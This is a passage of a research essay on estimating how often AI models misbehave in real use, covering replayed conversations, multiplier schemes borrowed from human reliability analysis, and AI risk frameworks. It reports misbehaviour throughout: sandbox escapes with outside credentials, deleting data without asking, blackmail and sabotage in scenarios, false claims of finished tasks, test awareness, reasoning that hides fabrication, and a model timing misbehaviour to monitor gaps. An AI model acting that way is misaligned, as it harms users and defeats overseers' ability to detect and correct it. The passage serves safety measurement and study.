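The conversion is a fixed multiplier if *a* is 1; otherwise, the multiplier changes as the test rate rises. OpenAI then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's rate in use from its test result.

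This is close to the multiplier scheme that an AI developer might want. In the seven categories where GPT-5.4 failed at least some of the difficult prompts, the estimates were within a factor of about 2.1 of the actual rates. But the line has two unknowns and was fitted to only three models, and the estimates may have been close mainly because the rates changed little between releases. Across the nine categories, the median error was about 1.9 for the fitted line, 1.5 for simulation and 1.4 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

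The line's estimates were far too low in the two categories where GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt. The estimate for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 per 100,000, compared with an actual rate of 11.4, and the estimate for extremism was 0.1, compared with 4.6. A failure rate of zero in testing was as hard to adjust here as it is in scenarios for AI agents.

Scores of zero also explain much of simulation's lead over the difficult prompts in predicting the direction of change. Simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts were right in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero, so the test gave no direction. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a difference too small to prove much.

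Simulation forecast rates more accurately than the fitted line in six of nine categories. This advantage is also uncertain, because for the forecasts made before the release, chance alone would produce a lead as large as the one observed about 13% of the time.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only OpenAI can sample its private conversations, but WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers had recent models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting misbehaviour rates with those in actual ChatGPT use. Each comparison uses the same model, so it tests how well a rate measured in one population of contexts predicts the rate in another.

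For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it replayed WildChat conversations and 1.75 when it replayed its own recent ones. The WildChat forecasts were more accurate than one might expect, given that those conversations were two to three years old and about two thirds of them had no more than two user messages.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories, and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. Since the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, the estimates are accurate enough to separate common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones. They are less useful for choosing between models. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave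 less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The rates carried over worst where the contexts differed most. For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to work with tools, such as calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Yet they give an average error of only 3.6 for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, including these six. The two figures must have been averaged differently, and one or two very large errors probably explain the 37-fold difference. People in 2023 seldom asked a chatbot to do long tasks with tools, so WildChat has few of the situations in which such failures arise.

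Rankings of models carried over much further. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to probe for serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common failings such as poor handling of uncertainty. Under either explanation, a developer still would not know how to convert a Petri score into a rate of misbehaviour in use.

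### Replaying an agent's work

The researchers need only a chat's text to replay it. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent edits files, runs programs and contacts other systems, and each step depends on what the last one returned. OpenAI usually can't restore all of those systems to their earlier state, and giving an unreleased model access to live ones could cause the harm the researchers are trying to forecast. They therefore have another language model invent the tools' responses.

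The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

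The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a later model, describes a newer use of the method. OpenAI replayed 54,218 staff coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Both models were given the same tasks, so differences in context can't explain the gap.

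The absolute rates are less certain because the reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model stated a suspicion, but this does not rule out unstated suspicion.

An average over ordinary tasks can also hide a large problem in a rare context. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attempted attacks on outsiders several times as often as Sol. Both results can be true, since OpenAI's staff presumably seldom give an agent a task like that. Replaying past work also doesn't show how to reduce the attacks, which the institute learned by changing the exercise's rules. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when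 they more explicitly prohibited it. The odds ratio is about 34, and measuring it requires an experiment that varies the instruction.

### Failures missing from the sample

OpenAI does not expect the method, at its current scale, to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. If users had a billion conversations with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times.

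Past conversations also won't represent future ones if a new model comes with new tools, or is good enough that people trust it with different work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across similar GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind. The new model also writes only one reply, in a conversation that the old model has shaped, so the replay could miss a tendency to lead users into trouble gradually over 20 messages. However, early trials with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

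The automated audit is meant to catch new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kinds of misbehaviour at rates above about 0.003%. That conclusion depends on the audit noticing any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

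The graders for dishonesty also depend on reading the model's reasoning. If a future model's reasoning no longer reveals that it is making something up, the measured rate will fall even if its honesty has not improved. Comparing the forecast with real use after release would not expose the problem, because the grader would miss lies there too. OpenAI reports that Astra can control what its reasoning shows better than Sol can.

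For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous contexts more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives the model broad permissions and conflicting instructions, and the model does something catastrophic in one in 10,000 of those and never elsewhere. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 1,000 of the dangerous kind and probably no catastrophe. If the developer instead replayed 100,000 dangerous conversations, about ten would end in catastrophe, a rate of 0.01%. Multiplying this by the context's share of use, 0.001, gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. The developer must know in advance which contexts are dangerous and how common they are, and must find 100,000 real examples among roughly 100 million conversations.

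## A trial multiplier scheme for AI and where the human model fails to fit

Replaying real work requires many examples, which a developer won't have for a context that rarely occurs. The developer may have only the misbehaviour rate from a scenario and a list of ways the scenario differs from the context. Human reliability analysis suggests how the developer could use the list to adjust the rate. The scheme below illustrates this with invented figures, in order to find where the method fails.

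### From a scenario rate to a context

1. Fix the version of the model, the behaviour and what counts as one opportunity. "Reads a file outside its folder during one coding task" is specific enough to count, but "is misaligned" is not.
2. Run a scenario often enough to get a usable scenario rate.
3. List the factors that differ between the scenario and the context, and merge any that always occur together.
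4. Set those factors at random over many runs, in several scenarios, and estimate an odds ratio for each.
5. Divide the odds of misbehaviour by the odds ratio for each factor that the context lacks, and multiply by the odds ratio for any factor that it adds.
6. Carry the uncertainty in each figure through to the result.
7. Compare the estimate with what monitoring finds in use.

Developers already collect some data for the last step. Anthropic reports, for example, that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

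Suppose a model misbehaves in 80 of 400 runs of a scenario, a rate of 20%. The scenario includes a goal conflict with an odds ratio of 1.5 and a threat with an odds ratio of 2, and the context has neither. The odds of misbehaviour are 1 to 4. Dividing them by 1.5 × 2 = 3 gives odds of 1 to 12, which is a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%.

With 400 runs, the 95% interval for the scenario's odds extends a factor of 1.28 in either direction. Suppose that the two odds ratios are uncertain by factors of 1.25 and 1.4. If the three errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

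√((ln 1.28)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.4)²) = 0.47,

which is a factor of 1.6. The estimate for the context is then 7.7%, with a range from about 5% to 12%.

That would be a very good result in human reliability analysis, but the range covers only chance variation in the runs. It holds only if the context has the same baseline as the scenario once the two factors are removed.

### How much the baseline can differ

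Claude Opus 4.1 is useful for testing that assumption because it misbehaved at least once in every environment that Järviniemi and colleagues used. Its rate was 78% in the alert environment, 7% in the one with the chip email, and 2.3% in a version of the leak scenario where someone falsely claims to write from the US Department of Justice. The odds of misbehaviour in the alert environment are about 146 times the odds in the Department of Justice version, whereas removing both factors in the invented example only divides the odds by 3.

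The table shows the estimates that result if the context's baseline odds could be up to 12 times higher or lower than the scenario's, a 144-fold range.

| | Lowest baseline | Same baseline as the scenario | Highest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing the two factors | 2.0% | 20% | 75% |
| After removing them | 0.7% | 7.7% | 50% |

The ranges in the two rows mostly overlap. A developer who skipped the adjustment would be wrong by a factor of 3 in the odds, while one who chose an unrepresentative scenario could be wrong by a factor of 12. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose odds differed at least 3,700-fold between two environments, the same calculation would give a range from about 0.1% to 84%. Running the original scenario another 10,000 times would not narrow any of these ranges.

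A defender of the scheme could reply that the developer would choose a scenario that resembles the context, rather than one at random, and that similar situations should have similar baselines. The data partly support this. In the three environments where the model can suppress a message to a chief executive, which differ only in what the message proposes, Opus 4.1's rates were 22%, 23% and 22%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 6%, 5% and 6%.

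However, the alert environment and the two leak environments also share a base scenario, in which the model handles a company's email, and Opus 4.1's rates in them were 78%, 36% and 2.3%. The difference seems to be that the first group keeps both the job and the forbidden act the same, while these three share only the job. A developer can therefore have some confidence in a baseline when only the details of the story change. When the act changes too, it is safer to write ten or more scenarios that resemble the context and report how widely their rates vary.

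### Rare contexts in the average

Errors in the baseline matter most in the contexts that contribute most to the unconditional rate. Suppose 0.1% of use falls in a dangerous context with a misbehaviour rate of 20%, and the rate elsewhere is 1 in 100,000. Out of 100,000 uses, 100 fall in the dangerous context and produce 20 cases of misbehaviour. The other 99,900 produce about one, so the dangerous context accounts for about 95% of all cases.

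Now suppose the dangerous context lacks the two factors, so its estimate is 7.7% with the wide range above, and its share of use is also uncertain. The table shows total cases per 100,000 uses.

| Share of use | Rate of 0.7% | Rate of 7.7% | Rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 1.7 | 8.7 | 51 |
| 0.3% | 3.1 | 24 | 151 |

If people use the model a million times a day, the central estimate is 87 cases a day, but the figure could be anywhere from 12 to about 1,500. A developer could hardly staff an incident team based on that range, let alone decide whether to release the model. In this example the rate is more uncertain than the share of use, so the developer should spend the next month on better scenarios for the dangerous context. Further work on the other 99.9% of use would barely change the total.

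### What the human and AI cases share

Human reliability analysts have never had good baselines either. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Source of the baseline | Source of the factors' effects | Check against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Tables of task steps, mostly extrapolated from other industries | Mostly judgement | With its short version, one team estimated 0.025 for a task that all seven crews failed |
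| HEART | Nine generic tasks | Judgement, later compared with published experiments | Precision of up to about 77% in one exercise |
| SPAR-H | One figure for diagnosis and one for action | Mostly ratios of THERP's entries | Probably too small an effect for a misleading indicator |
| Twelve-factor AI study | Measured for each model in each environment | Factors set at random | No comparison with ordinary use |
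| OpenAI's replays | Measured on real conversations | None needed | Median error of a factor of 1.5 |

Rankings hold up better than absolute rates in both fields, whether the Halden analysts rank tasks or AI researchers rank models by their scores on ordinary chats and artificial probes.

Factors also overlap in both human and AI cases, but an AI tester can separate them by assigning each at random. Nobody can randomly assign the level of stress in a reactor emergency.

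Another advantage is that an AI can be tested many times, whereas the Halden study had 14 crews. At misbehaviour rates around 20%, a tester needs about 1,400 runs with a factor and 1,400 without it to estimate its odds ratio to within 20% in either direction, with 95% confidence. The same runs can be used for every factor on the list, because each run sets all of them at random. The advantage shrinks for rare behaviour, and at rates around 1% the tester would need about 23,000 runs of each kind.

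Random assignment can also show which factors make a scenario look like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how each of their factors changed the odds that a Claude 4.5 model would voice suspicion. Goal conflicts and threats each at most roughly doubled the odds, though the researchers had expected these to matter most because the scenarios discuss them at length. Small details about oversight, or about whether misbehaviour would succeed, mattered about as much. The researchers also considered estimating how suspicion affects misbehaviour, but their data gave no strong evidence on this.

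### Provoked baselines, deliberate acts and differences between models

The scheme starts from a provocative scenario, whereas THERP starts from ordinary conditions. The natural remedy is to start from ordinary use and adjust upwards. Suppose replayed conversations give a misbehaviour rate of 0.06%, and a rare context differs from them by two factors with odds ratios of 1.5 and 2. The estimated rate in that context is then 0.18%. This avoids the provoked baseline, but the odds ratios still come from scenarios where misbehaviour is common, and they must also hold where it is hundreds of times rarer. The tool-naming experiment suggests that they do for some models and not others, so the developer would need to check.

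A deeper objection is that a model's misbehaviour may be a choice. Choices also have frequencies that a tester can measure, which partly weakens the objection. It is harder to answer when the agent responds to the safeguards, like a saboteur who waits for an alarm to break. Suppose that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and that a monitor misses one case in 100. If the two are independent, one task in 100,000 ends in undetected misbehaviour. But if the model misbehaves only when it has found a gap in the monitoring, the rate is one in 1,000.

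No multiplier for the monitor can fix that, but the tester can run the model and the monitor together and count the cases that get through. This measures how often both fail together, without assuming that they fail independently. The count covers only the monitors the tester has and the strategies the model uses in the test, so it would miss a model that waits for a better opportunity than the test offers.

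The effects of factors also differ between models, and the human methods are little help here because they assume a reasonably uniform population of trained operators. The obvious answer is to estimate each model's odds ratios separately, which is feasible by the sums above unless the behaviour is very rare. Estimates from one model may also be of some use for others from the same company. When the twelve-factor researchers compared the eight goals they had assigned, the pattern of effects was more consistent within a developer's models than between developers, but they found the results otherwise hard to interpret.

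### Training that changes the agent

SPAR-H has a multiplier for low experience and training, which can leave crew members without a skill but doesn't make them different people. Training creates the agent in an AI model, so a developer who trains the model further changes the agent whose baseline they measured.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the resulting models in three scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average misbehaviour rates.

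| Further training | Misbehaviour rate | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – |
| Examples of declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% | 1.6 |
| Similar examples, in which the model also reasons about its values | 3% | 9 |
| Examples of giving thoughtful advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% | 28 |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of each reply | 19% | 1.2 |

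In the final rewrite, Claude revised each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

An analyst using the worksheet would probably give the second and third rows of the table the same rating for training, since both models were trained on examples of declining in situations like the test. Yet one set of examples reduced the odds nearly six times as much as the other. The advice set contained no situations in which the AI itself was tempted, and it used about a tenth as much text as the smaller of the two sets built on similar scenarios.

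The results outside the test are a bigger problem for a multiplier. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations close to the test lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs of a scenario and 0.1% of the time in some context of use, so the odds differ by a factor of 250. The developer then trains it on similar scenarios, and the scenario rate falls to 1%. If its behaviour in the context of use has not changed, the rate there is still 0.1%, but a developer who kept the old factor of 250 would estimate 0.004%, which is 25 times too low.

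*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by a former ExxonMobil engineer, describes the danger in terms from oil refining. Operators notice an evident failure in normal running, as a driver notices a flat tyre. A hidden failure is like a flat spare, which the driver discovers only when it is needed. The engineer warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can turn evident failures into hidden ones.

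This is a reason to keep some tests out of training, but it doesn't show that training never improves behaviour in general. The model trained on the advice examples also did best overall in a broader automated assessment, which covered failures the examples weren't written to target. However, *Teaching Claude Why* cautions that other developers might not get the same results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution. On one standard test, no version showed blatant misalignment, but the share of subtly misaligned answers rose from 1% to between 15% and 40%, depending on how the constitution presented its rules. Some of those answers concerned politically sensitive questions, so the increase may overstate the harm. Two versions also forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model declined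 to do when given the same prompt.

A developer should therefore treat each trained model as a new agent with an unknown baseline and unknown odds ratios. Human reliability analysts do something similar when they move to another plant, although they can expect the new crew to share general human traits with the old one.

### New versions

Control-room crews change slowly. Analysts still use numbers from THERP's 1983 handbook, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) point out in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models several times a year.

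*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of test scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The change of version divided the odds by 20, a larger reduction than removing seven factors that each multiply the odds by 1.5. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its rate in use may have fallen by less.

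New versions can also be worse. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An old estimate is therefore not a reliable upper limit. It also doesn't cover failures nobody had looked for when the tests were written. A year after the blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues described frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

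According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A multiplier is a sensible way to describe the difference between them because the safeguards are a condition that Anthropic adds to a fixed agent, whereas the agent itself changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

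The procedure can carry over from one model version to the next. The developer can keep the list of factors and the software, run old and new models through the same scenarios, and replace all the numbers. The old odds ratios would serve as a first guess that a few thousand runs could overturn. However, published scenarios may end up in a later model's training data. Researchers have long suspected that models behave differently when told to reason under a label common in alignment tests, and the twelve-factor study found a small effect of this kind for one label in the most capable group of models. Developers therefore need new scenarios as well as old ones, and each new scenario has its own baseline.

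Skogstad, Boring and Hayes reach a similar view by considering people who work alongside AI. They doubt that the existing multipliers suit even that case, because nobody had AI systems in mind when setting them. They add that any analysis of a system that keeps learning will soon be out of date. They would prefer new task types and factors designed for AI. In 2024, they remarked that treating an AI system more like a person than like software seemed to be science fiction.

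### Published schemes

Several groups have proposed ways to apply risk assessment to AI agents, and each gives up something that the trial scheme tries to provide.

Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, look for counterparts to control-room operators' performance shaping factors in self-driving vehicles that remote operators supervise.

| Factor for a person | Counterpart for the driving system |
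|---|---|
| Attention | How the system allocates its computing resources |
| Fatigue and alertness | Condition of the sensors, and available energy, memory and processing power |
| Experience | "System maturity": the data and tests behind the system, and the conditions in which it has certification to drive |
| Stress and a sense of urgency | Risk tolerance, such as safety margins and the thresholds for a fallback manoeuvre |

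Correa-Jullian and colleagues offer no multipliers, so the result is a sensible checklist. The last row shows how a factor can change when it is applied to a machine instead of a person. Stress varies with the situation, whereas an engineer chooses a safety margin. They also expect no individual variation within a fleet. If one human driver in 100 has a dangerous habit, 1% of cars are at risk. With identical software, the habit is in every car or in none, so the failures of different vehicles are heavily dependent. Failures across copies of one language model are heavily dependent for the same reason.

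In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 29 tasks to score a model on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring. They multiply the three scores because they reason that an AI system escapes human control only if all three are present. A model that scores 0.9 on motive, 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on evasion has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 on each, but its product is lower (0.08 against 0.125), which reflects that it would probably be caught.

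They then tested 13 models in 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. Deliberate misbehaviour calls for measuring both together. Across models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual scenarios it was weaker, at 0.51 to 0.64 in the four groups of scenarios. Some of that weakness must be noise, since a failure rate estimated from 20 cases can be off by 20 percentage points.

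This is respectable evidence that the score can rank models, but a correlation reveals little about absolute rates. The scenarios are far from ordinary use. In one, the instructions tell the agent to keep a secret copy of malicious code, so a failure there may reflect obedience more than motive. The researchers also built every scenario by combining one aspect from each of their three factors, which favours a score made from the same factors. A developer could reasonably use the score to decide which model to examine first.

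Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, aim for absolute estimates but give up precision. Assessors trace paths from a property of an AI system to a harm in society and put the likelihood and severity of each into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They must also write down their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues say they do not simply copy the nuclear method because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and combine these mathematically, as engineers can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. How the network makes decisions can also change with each round of training, and it may fail in ways that nobody had anticipated.

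Bands suit the evidence better than a precise figure like 7.7%. Removing the two factors in the trial scheme moves an estimate by about half an order of magnitude, and the uncertainty in the baseline spans nearly two. MIRI's engineer notes that refineries also round their probabilities to the nearest power of ten, even though they have decades of failure records. Someone must still choose the band, however, and the Halden analysts often disagreed by far more than one band. People assessing AI have less to go on. If they write down their assumptions, a second assessor can at least see where they disagree.

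Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, go further and set propensity aside because they think its role in loss of control is too poorly understood. They focus on the context in which people deploy a system, the resources it can reach and the permissions it has, and they don't estimate likelihoods. They recommend, for example, that a developer ask whether an agent needs a given tool at all, and grant it only the minimum permissions for its task. That is good advice at any misbehaviour rate. But an agent without access to a company's servers can't repair them, and a developer deciding whether the access is worth the risk would still want an estimate of the misbehaviour rate.

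Their categories could still help with the trial scheme. A developer can count the sessions in which an agent had write access to a live server and no human approved its actions, but it cannot search its logs for "situations in which the model feels threatened". If contexts were defined by access and permissions, the developer could therefore measure each one's share of use, which is one of the two quantities needed to calculate the average.
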